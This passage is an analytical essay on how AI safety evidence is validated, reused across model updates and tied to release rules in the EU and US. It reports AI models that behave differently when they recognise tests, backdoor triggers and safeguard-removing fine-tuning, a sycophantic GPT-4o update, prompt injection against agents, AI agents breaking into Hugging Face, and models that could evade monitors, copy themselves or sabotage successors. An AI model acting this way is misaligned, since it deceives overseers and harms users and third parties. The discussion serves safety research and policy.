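Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using safe tasks that resemble dangerous ones to estimate an AI model's *uplift*. Uplift is how well people do at a harmful task with the model's help, divided by how well they do with ordinary tools such as web search. Because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, researchers could ask them to plan how to make a harmless protein from mail-order materials. Researchers would rate tasks on features such as the expertise and equipment they require, and check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They could also use past trials to estimate a new model's uplift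 from its benchmark scores, and run new human trials only as spot checks or when the estimate crosses a danger threshold.

This could save a lot of time, because trials with people can take months. But the proposed standard of proof is low. The threshold is an R² above 0.25 in the main text but a correlation of at least 0.25 in the appendix, which is an R² of only about 0.06. In the invented cancer example earlier, an R² of 0.66 was too weak to be much use in practice. There is also very little data. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, which used different tasks and methods, and only five gave an uplift figure.

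Researchers can also build models with deliberate flaws and see whether a test finds the flaws. They call these models *model organisms*, after the mice and flies that biologists study. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Because they had created the flaw, they could check that the method worked.

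Researchers can use flawed models as the positive controls that Kaur recommends, and sound models to measure how often the test raises a false alarm. Suppose a test catches 18 of 20 flawed models and wrongly flags 2 of 20 sound ones. If those rates are exactly right, a pass divides the odds that a model is flawed by nine. But with only 20 models of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be as bad as 68% and 32%, in which case a pass would only roughly halve the odds. Researchers would need many more models to narrow this range, and slight variations on a single flawed model would not count as independent cases.

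Using more models would not settle whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. A flaw that researchers can train into a model in a few weeks may be easier to find than one that develops unnoticed over months of training. Kaur adds that if the real model recognises tests and the reference model doesn't, the test will look more reliable than it is. For now, planted flaws are better for rejecting tests than for approving them. If a test misses planted flaws, a developer has little reason to trust it to find unknown ones.

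## Carrying evidence and proofs from one AI system to the next

Validating a safety test takes a lot of work, and developers replace AI models within months, so it matters how much of the evidence about one model still counts for the next. The EU's code of practice lets developers skip some duties for a model that seems no riskier than one already assessed, but this mainly helps weaker models. Evidence about security and procedures can often carry over, while evidence about behaviour usually can't. In one experiment, further training on ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, removed most of a model's safeguards. Mathematical proofs carry over well when they concern the ordinary software around a model, but nobody can yet prove that a large model behaves safely.

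### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Developers who sign it assess each model for *systemic risks*, such as helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control, and then report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules applied to new models from August 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026.

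Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out when a developer can lean on an earlier assessment. The developer first chooses a *safe reference model*. Either a full assessment has found this model's risks acceptable, or the model was on the market before the Code came out. The developer must know enough about how it works and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if:

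- the developer foresees no "materially different systemic risk scenario"
- its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model
- there are "no known differences" in its design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and no other reasons to expect an increase.

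The developer may ignore a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the text, adds that the benchmarks must measure both general capabilities and those relevant to the risk. The July 2025 PDF doesn't include those words, and Zacherl (2025), who was one of the Code's vice-chairs, tells readers in *Code of Practice* to treat the official PDFs as authoritative.

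If a model qualifies, its developer can skip four duties:

| Duty the developer can skip | When |
|---|---|
| Having independent outside experts evaluate the model before release | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| Giving outside evaluators free access after release | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| Updating the report to the AI Office every six months | The model qualifies for every risk identified |
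| Publishing a summary of the report | The model qualifies |

The developer must still run its own evaluations, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies. This is almost the reverse of the rule for generic drugs, because the developer still does most of its own testing but drops the outside evaluation. Yet outside evaluators are the most likely to notice that a developer has misjudged how similar two models are.

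The clause probably saves little time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so skipping the outside ones might save about a month, or less if they would have run alongside the developer's own.

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, illustrates the clause's purpose with an example in which Anthropic trains three models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and releases them together. Campos expects most of the effort to go into Opus if Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two. The four explicit waivers don't reduce the work quite that much. Because of the benchmark condition, the clause also does little for a successor more capable than any earlier model, whose assessment developers would most like to shorten.

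### How the clause compares with other ways of reusing evidence

The Code includes a version of each of the four steps that aviation and drug regulators use.

| Step | Aircraft components and generic drugs | The EU clause |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what the regulator accepted | An exact software version or drug formula | A reference model, which may never have had a full assessment |
| State the conditions for reuse | A list of assumptions and limits | The reference model's report lists foreseeable conditions that would undermine its assessment |
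| Show that the new product meets them | Unchanged code, or the same active ingredient | Similar risk scenarios and no known dangerous differences |
| Test what is different | Repeat the affected tests, or measure blood levels | Compare scores on lightweight benchmarks |

Accepting any model that was on the market before July 2025 as a reference resembles the US rule that let manufacturers compare medical devices with ones sold before 1976. The danger is smaller here because those models are weaker than current ones, and a new model can't score higher than its reference. The Code is less clear about whether a model that qualified under the clause can become the reference for another. A reference released after the Code must have completed the full assessment, which suggests that it can't, but an explicit ban would be safer. Without one, small gains could add up from one model to the next,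 as small differences did with metal hip implants.

The third condition has a loophole, because a developer that hasn't looked for differences won't know of any. The Code limits this by requiring the developer to run up-to-date evaluations and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. But it doesn't put a number on "negligible", whereas the test for generic drugs has exact limits. On a benchmark with 100 questions, a model that scores 60% could plausibly have a true score from 50% to 70%, so two models could get equal scores and still differ a lot.

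If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the duties it skipped. That is long enough that a model may be out of date by then. Other parts of the Code should work faster. A serious incident involving a similar model is a reason to update the assessment, and the developer must restrict or withdraw a model whose risks it no longer finds acceptable.

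No developer seems to have said publicly that it has used the clause. METR, which evaluates AI models, includes a section on similarly safe models in a template that developers can adapt (METR, 2025). Outsiders might not notice if a developer did use the clause, because the developer sends its justification privately to the AI Office and no longer has to publish a summary.

### Which parts of a safety case survive an update

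The EU clause compares whole models. A developer could instead divide the argument for safety into parts and redo only those that an update affects. Some parts depend much less on the model than others:

| Part of the safety case | Does it survive a new model? | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff responsibilities, incident reporting and shutdown procedures | Usually | A model that acts too fast for the procedure |
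| Security of the computers that store the model | Mostly | A more capable model attracts stronger thieves, or could itself attack from inside |
| Filters and monitoring | The software does, but its measured success rate may not | Answers or reasoning that the monitor can no longer interpret |
| What the model is able to do | No | Any further training, new tools or more computing time per answer |
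| How the model tends to behave | No | Any further training, or new instructions |

Even the more durable parts therefore need a quick review. Samwald and colleagues require developers to base their security goals on their models' current and expected capabilities. They also list sabotage by the model itself as an insider threat.

How long a safety case lasts also depends on the kind of argument it makes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of argument, which are that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. Gains in capability can immediately defeat an argument from inability. An argument from safeguards can last longer if the new model still can't get around them. An argument from trust depends on the model's tendencies, so it needs new evidence after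 every round of training.

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how strong each part has to be. They took a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Suppose an update leaves four of the parts alone but lowers confidence in the other three to 90% each:

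0.993⁴ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.71

The developer has kept more than half of the evidence, but confidence in the fragment has fallen to 71%. Reuse saves work on the four unaffected parts but doesn't make up for old evidence in the other three. The calculation assumes that doubts about each part are independent. Confidence would fall less for a claim with several separate lines of support.

Some safety engineers object to dividing the safety case at all. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a proposal for a separate safety case covering the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. In the Code's example, training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify, so an improvement in one part of the case can weaken the part about monitoring. Such interactions are a good reason to write down what each part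 assumes about the others, as aerospace engineers do in modular safety cases, but they don't seem to justify redoing everything after each update.

Feakins and colleagues' broader criticism is that AI safety cases usually come after the model is finished. The developer tests the model, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe to release. In aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to record hazards and design decisions from the start and to keep the case up to date until they retire the system. These records would also help with reuse, because developers can't check whether an update breaks an assumption that was never written down. The engineers who reused Ariane 4's software had this problem.

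In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose reusable templates, including one for systems whose models keep changing. They would link the claims in a safety case to live measurements, which should help developers notice when a claim needs review. Their worked example is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, so the method still needs to be tested on a frontier model.

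Lee and colleagues also point out that many companies build products on a model that someone else controls and may update without notice. An update can immediately make such a company's safety case obsolete. Under the EU Code, the company can ask the model's developer for current documentation and should normally get it within 14 days, but it has no reason to ask if it doesn't know the model has changed.

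### How small changes alter a model's behaviour

A small amount of further training can invalidate earlier evidence that a model is safe. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of harmful answers, and the share of test requests it answered harmfully rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. In a separate test, training on an ordinary set of instructions and answers raised the rate from about 5% to just over 30%, even though nobody had tried to weaken the model's safeguards.

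A model altered in this way might score no higher on any capability benchmark. It could meet the benchmark condition in the EU clause while being far more dangerous than its reference model, and only a test of its safeguards would show this.

Narrow training can also affect unrelated behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers made claims such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so. The effect almost disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same faulty code for a security class. The size of a change to a model and the topic of the training data are therefore poor guides to how its behaviour will change.

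Betley's team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. Its other bad behaviour also appeared only with that phrase. A developer who compared the old and new models without using the phrase would have found almost no difference.

Even compressing a model can change its behavior, so evidence about the full model doesn't automatically cover the compressed one. Companies often store a model's numbers less precisely to run it on cheaper computers. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision but writes insecure code after this kind of compression. Ordinary compression usually has much smaller effects.

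Developers can miss such changes in their own products. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual evaluations and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery.

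Evaluators can also mistake a change in a model's behaviour for a change in its ability. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", so neither could do the task, and the model's ability probably hadn't changed much.

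These models are all old, and the exact rates may not apply to newer ones. But the results suggest that a system should count as unchanged only if its model file, instructions, tools, filters and computing time per answer are all the same. A developer can check the file automatically by comparing digital fingerprints. The Code similarly treats further training, extra tools and more computing time as possible reasons to redo an assessment.

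For anything else, the developer has to test whether the new model is worse. Suppose the old model fails on a share *p* of prompts, and the developer wants to show that the new one's rate is at most *m* higher. If the two are in fact equally safe, the number of independent prompts that each model needs is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ m²

The two numbers in the first bracket allow a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model that is worse by *m*, and a 20% risk of failing one that is equally safe. If the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the developer will accept at most one percentage point more, each model needs about 1,200 prompts. If both figures are 0.1%, each needs about 12,400. A computer can run that many in a few hours, but the comparison covers only the kinds of prompt the developer thought to include.

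### What engineers can prove about AI systems

A proof would remove that weakness for whatever property it covers. Proofs are easiest for the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that decides which files the model can open. These proofs don't depend on how the model behaves, so they still hold when a developer replaces it. Amazon, for example, has begun to use Cedar, its partly proved permissions language, to control which tools AI agents may use.

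Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues applied a similar idea to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a document to Bob, whose address is in meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes could add an instruction to send the document elsewhere. Their system, CaMeL (2025), uses one model that receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the notes but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a security policy. With its security guarantee, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

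The guarantee doesn't depend on either model being trustworthy, so it should still hold after either one is upgraded. It doesn't ensure that their answers are true, so an attacker could still plant false information that the second model repeats in a summary. As with other verified systems, mistakes are likely to remain in the policy and in the connections to software outside the proof.

Engineers can also prove properties of small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each has 300 *neurons*, simple units that add up their inputs and pass on the total, or zero if the total is negative. They proved, for instance, that certain networks would never advise a turn in the wrong direction in particular situations. They could state such properties precisely because the networks' inputs are physical quantities, such as distance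 and speed.

A tiny example shows how a proof of this kind works. Suppose *x* is between 0 and 1, and a network has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

output = h₁ + h₂

An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The tool first finds the range of each neuron separately. Neither can exceed 1, so the output can't exceed 2, but that bound is too weak to prove the property. The tool then splits the problem in half. If *x* is at most 0.5, h₁ is zero and the output is at most 1. If *x* is at least 0.5, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so the output is at most 1.5. Together, the two cases prove the property for all of the infinitely many values of *x*.

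Larger networks need many more splits. With 300 neurons that can each be on or off, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good tools avoid checking nearly all of them, and some have produced proofs about image-recognition networks with more than 100 million adjustable numbers. But those proofs typically show only that very small changes to one picture don't change the network's answer. The drone networks have about 13,000 adjustable numbers each, while a frontier model can have hundreds of billions or more.

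Engineers can partly reuse these proofs when a network changes slightly. Shubham Ugare and colleagues reported in 2023 that their tool, IVAN, records which splits worked for the original network and tries them first on the new one. It was 2.4 times as fast as starting the proof again for some image networks and 3.8 times as fast for the drone networks. As with seL4's saved proofs, the tool still checks every step against the new version.

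Researchers have made some progress on *transformers*, the type of network behind modern language models. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracy levels for very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. They tried the same proof strategies on 151 separately trained networks. They found that understanding how a network worked could make a proof much shorter, but that small unexplained errors added up and weakened the result. Such errors will probably be a serious obstacle for larger models.

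Better tools would not solve the harder problem of specifying what to prove. "The output never contains this word" is easy to state, but a simple filter can enforce it without a proof. Nobody knows how to state "the answer will not help anyone hurt people" in terms of the numbers inside a model. Whether an answer would help someone hurt people depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next.

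### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposed a way around this. They would prove that an AI system's actions are safe according to a mathematical model of the world. Their approach, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect things outside it
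- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

An AI system could, for example, help balance an electricity grid. The world model describes how the grid responds to changes in supply, and the specification sets limits on voltage and frequency. The AI system proposes a plan with a proof that the chance of breaking those limits is below, say, one in a million. If the proof fails, the grid goes back to a simpler controller.

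With this approach, an operator could replace the AI system and reuse the world model, the specification and the verifier. The British research agency ARIA set up a £59 million programme to develop the idea. The EU Code gives "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as an example of a safety measure developers could use.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof applies to symbols, so it holds in the physical world only to the extent that the symbols describe that world accurately. Engineers can describe an electricity grid fairly well, but proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body, which is far beyond current biology. It would also require accurate data about the starting conditions, which are often impossible to measure.

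Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any guarantee depends on the world model, but argue that the model can include uncertainty and make cautious assumptions, and that AI could help people build it. This reply is reasonable for power grids, factories and other systems that engineers already simulate, but much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, because the world model would have to include those people. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore more promising for using AI in particular machines than for certifying a frontier model.

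### Aviation's draft rules for machine learning

Aviation regulators have also started with particular machines. DO-178C doesn't work well for neural networks, because engineers can't trace each of a network's weights to a requirement. Its coverage rules are also of very little use. A network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, so a few tests can run every line without showing whether the network learned the right thing.

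Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been writing a standard, ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe). It was still a draft in late 2025, well behind schedule. EASA published guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, with comments open until February 2026.

The general approach replaces evidence about code with evidence about data and training. Developers first define the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the network will work. For a camera that finds runways, these could include the range of distances, weather and light. They show that the training data covers those conditions, and keep separate data for the final tests. After training, they freeze the network and write a precise description of it. Other engineers can then turn that description into aircraft software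 and check the result much as they would under DO-178C. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have also studied using formal proof as part of this evidence, for a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last.

The draft standard doesn't cover networks that keep learning in flight. A network retrained on the ground is a changed product. Its developer could probably reuse the requirements, the reviewed data and much of the paperwork, but would have to test the network's behaviour again.

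An AI developer could adopt much of this now, especially tying each piece of evidence to one frozen version. The operational design domain is harder to copy. Engineers can list the conditions in which a camera system will be used to detect a runway, but developers sell general-purpose models for uses that nobody has specified.

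## Releasing an AI model before its evidence is complete

An AI developer could release a model to a limited group of users while it collects the remaining evidence, much as a company sells a drug with accelerated approval while it runs a confirmatory trial. If the monitoring is good, a few weeks of limited use can reveal a fault that appears once in 100,000 sessions. Limited release doesn't work for irreversible harm, or for a model that hides what it is doing. By late 2026 neither the United States nor the EU required developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The US government had chosen voluntary checks, while the EU could demand a model's withdrawal after release.

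### The parts of a conditional release

Suppose a developer offers a new coding agent to 2,000 business customers for 30 days and looks for cases of the agent using a password without permission. It announces beforehand that one confirmed case will end the release. It also promises to cut off access on day 45 unless an outside evaluator has confirmed the results. Developers already take some of these steps, but not all.

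| Part | What it is for | At AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Limits the damage from a fault | Common for the most capable models |
| Named confirming study | Settles in advance what evidence is missing | Developers monitor use, but none seems to make wider release depend on a named study |
| Deadline | Makes delay costly for the developer | None seems to set one |
| Withdrawal trigger | Fixes in advance what result ends the release | The EU code requires withdrawal if the risk becomes unacceptable, but the developer decides when that is |
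| Outside judge | Takes the decision away from the company that profits | Outside evaluators test some models but can't stop a release |

Limited access helps little without the other parts. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". A few days may be enough to find common faults but not rare ones.

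A deadline matters because a developer can keep earning money without good evidence, as the maker of Makena did. If access ended automatically at the deadline, the developer would no longer benefit from delay.

A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer can't see it. The conditional period therefore has to come before publication, while the developer still runs the model on its own computers. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 more gradually, publishing four versions from smallest to largest over about nine months and looking for misuse along the way. It could have held back the next version but couldn't have recalled those already published.

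### How long a limited release has to last

If the coding agent's 2,000 customers each start ten sessions a day, the developer can monitor 20,000 sessions a day. Suppose the agent misuses a password once in 100,000 sessions. By the same calculation as for clean test results, the developer needs about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. That takes 15 days if the monitor catches every case. If it catches half, the developer sees one case per 200,000 sessions and needs 30 days.

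| Share of failures the monitor catches | Sessions needed | Days at 20,000 a day | Failures likely to happen in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300,000 | 15 | 3 |
| Half | 600,000 | 30 | 6 |
| One in 10 | 3 million | 150 | 30 |
| One in 100 | 30 million | 1,500 | 300 |

With a monitor that catches one failure in 100, the study would take about four years, far longer than most models stay in use. Better monitoring is therefore one of the most useful ways to shorten a conditional release, and it also means fewer people suffer the failure before the developer finds it.

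A full release would expose the fault sooner but do more harm. At 20 million sessions a day, the developer would reach 300,000 sessions in about 22 minutes, but the agent would misuse a password about 200 times on the first day. With limited access, it would misuse one about once every five days, which would give the developer time to investigate.

A strict withdrawal trigger also stops some good models. If one failure ends the release, an agent that fails on average once in a million sessions has a 26% chance of being withdrawn within 300,000 sessions, even though it is ten times safer than the one in the example. The developer could instead pause the release, look for the cause and restart the count after fixing it.

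The arithmetic also holds only if the first users resemble later ones. Selected business customers are unlikely to include many criminals, so a month without incidents among them is weak evidence about what criminals could do with the agent. The developer could widen access in steps and monitor each new group, but each step would take time.

### Harms that no limited release can test safely

By the time the developer has a 95% chance of seeing the fault, about three failures have probably happened. That may be acceptable if each failure is a wrong refund or a deleted file that the customer can restore, but not if one failure could help someone start an epidemic. Limiting the number of users makes a catastrophe less likely but no less severe, so when the harm would be irreversible, the developer needs strong evidence before the first user gets access.

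Harm can also come long after the session that caused it. Someone who gets help with a weapon in March may not use the weapon until the following year, so the 30 days could pass without any visible failure.

Deliberate concealment by users or the model makes the share of failures a monitor catches unknown. A user can split a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions and ask them from several accounts. A model that recognises monitoring might behave well until the monitoring ends. Testing the monitor with planted faults can't establish how many real failures it catches, because real ones may be harder to detect. If the monitor can't detect concealed failures at all, monitoring more sessions won't reveal them.

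Some harm may happen before a model is released. In July 2026 many AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also warns that a model used inside a company could secretly run copies of itself or sabotage the training of its successor. Conditions on release would come too late for these risks, so a developer would also need limits on internal use and someone to check them during training.

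### The case for and against an FDA for AI

A regulator could enforce all five conditions if developers needed its permission to release a model. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation and define it as compulsory testing combined with a veto. Even a drug company that already has profitable products has reason to keep the regulator's trust, because it expects much of its future income to come from new drugs that the regulator could veto. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months might have a similar incentive.

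The table compares drugs and AI on the conditions that Carpenter and Ezell think such a system needs.

| What the regulator must be able to do | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the product and who is responsible | A known company submits one molecule | Companies that build on a model can change its risks but may lack the information to test it |
| See the tests and know what to look for | Companies register their trials, and doctors know most of the likely harms | Developers may not document internal tests, and some harms are ones nobody has imagined |
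| Detect products that avoid approval | Doctors, insurers and the police make large-scale evasion difficult | Developers could move abroad, though large training runs need computing power that a regulator could track |

They consider the biggest obstacles to be enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic harm.

Governments could start with lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, and use them to learn what to measure. US drug regulation developed in a similar way. It began with a 1906 law that let officials inspect and remove drugs already on sale, and Congress added review before sale in the 1930s. But drug regulation took most of a century to develop, partly in response to disasters. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks may be hard to recover from, so governments might not get the chance to learn from a disaster.

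The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA has the most influence just before a drug goes on sale, because the company can't sell the drug without its permission, and that this influence drops sharply afterwards. The late confirmatory trials described earlier support this. A regulator that allowed early release of an AI model would therefore need the conditions in writing before it gave permission, with an expiry date that took effect without a new decision.

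AI Now, a research institute that studies the power of technology companies, takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks the FDA's methods suit particular uses of AI, such as a program that reads scans, better than general-purpose models, whose possible harms nobody can list in full. For general-purpose models, the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. Testing each use makes it easier to define success and failure, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before there was a finished product to test.

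AI Now also values the FDA as a source of knowledge, because companies learned much more about how their drugs worked by gathering the evidence they needed for approval. AI Now wants AI developers to show that their products have benefits as well as acceptable risks, so that a regulator can compare the two.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues the opposite, that delaying approval can also kill people. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to this and similar drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. A frontier model may be out of date within 10 to 15 months, and holding it back could slow progress in medicine, cybersecurity and many other fields at once. The article also argues that large companies have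 the money to hire lawyers and wait for approval, while start-ups and university laboratories don't, and that requiring government approval for tools that produce speech could violate the US Constitution.

The argument about delay is strong against a review that takes years, but much weaker against a limited release of 15 or 30 days, during which some customers already have the model. A bad drug also mainly harms the patients who take it, while a model that helps with cyberattacks harms people who never chose to use it and who may get little of the benefit of a fast release.

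The article prefers voluntary testing, shared standards and early access for cybersecurity teams. The US government chose a similar approach in 2026.

### The US move to voluntary checks

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The policy that followed was much less strict.

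| Date in 2026 | US action |
|---|---|
| 21 May | President Trump postpones an order on AI and cybersecurity hours before the planned signing |
| 2 June | He signs a revised order that sets up voluntary checks before release |
| 3 August | The administration says it has finished the framework for the checks |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 4 October | Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy |
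| 5 November | The Justice Department announces a task force on crimes and lawsuits involving AI |

Even the order that Trump postponed would have been voluntary. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the draft would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, but explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Trump said he didn't want to endanger the US lead over China. Press reports cited by Görgen say that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to Trump shortly before he changed his mind.

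The signed order cut the review period to 30 days (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*) and ruled out compulsory licensing (White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models the framework would cover (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). By late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for voluntary review, and the White House was pressing Meta to join (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

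Thirty days could be enough for a useful set of tests, but the review comes before release, so it can't show what ordinary users will do with a model. It also concentrates on cybersecurity and leaves out many other risks.

Secrecy is a bigger weakness. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had still not published the framework. Görgen contrasts the role of the intelligence agencies with that of the FDA, a civilian agency whose rules are open to public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court. Publishing a test of hacking abilities could help attackers or let developers train models to pass it, and these are good reasons to keep the test secret. They don't apply to the basic procedure, such as who decides and what happens after a bad result.

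The secrecy may also favour large companies, which is one of the main complaints about an FDA for AI. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. A voluntary system can therefore be unfair in some of the same ways as a licensing system.

Customers might still pressure developers to take the checks seriously. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks and other regulated companies could come to treat a government assessment as a seal of inspection. Insurers put similar pressure on drug companies by refusing to pay for a product. But an assessment is of little use to a bank that doesn't know what the government tested or how the model performed.

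The September accord covers more than cybersecurity. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

- controls on models during training and use, covering hacking and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor that checks them independently
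- an independent committee of the company's board that reads the audit reports and makes the company fix any problems.

The structure is sensible, but the accord is one page long and has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". The company's board also makes the final decision, and if it ignored a bad audit, nobody outside the company could use the accord to delay the release.

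Later steps had not filled this gap by late November. The Super Intelligence Force was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies. The Justice Department's task force will coordinate prosecutions and civil cases, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Both agencies mainly act after something has gone wrong.

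### What the EU can enforce

The EU doesn't approve frontier models before release either, but it has stronger powers afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can call on the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the AI Act, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

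These powers could support a conditional release, because the Commission can act as an outside judge and the fines give developers a reason to comply. But the Act doesn't set an expiry date for a model's release, so the Commission still has to build a case while people use the model. The Commission can also demand a recall, but it can't retrieve published weights from every computer that holds a copy.

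### When OpenAI's own tests stopped a launch

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what OpenAI had authorised it to do. Reuters (2026) reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

The decision is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a launch, even when delay is expensive and rivals are close behind, but weaker evidence that they usually will. OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and could change its mind without anyone's permission. It was also under close scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it had unusually strong reasons to be careful. Outsiders can count the launches a company cancels, but they seldom hear about worrying results it decides to ignore. Boeing,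 for example, didn't tell the FAA when one of its test pilots described a simulated MCAS failure as catastrophic.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators could make such results harder to ignore. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

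The arrangement resembles the FAA's use of Boeing engineers to check Boeing's designs, because in both cases the checkers work closely with the company and know its product well. The main differences are who employs the checkers and what they can do.

| | Boeing's delegated staff | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Boeing | METR |
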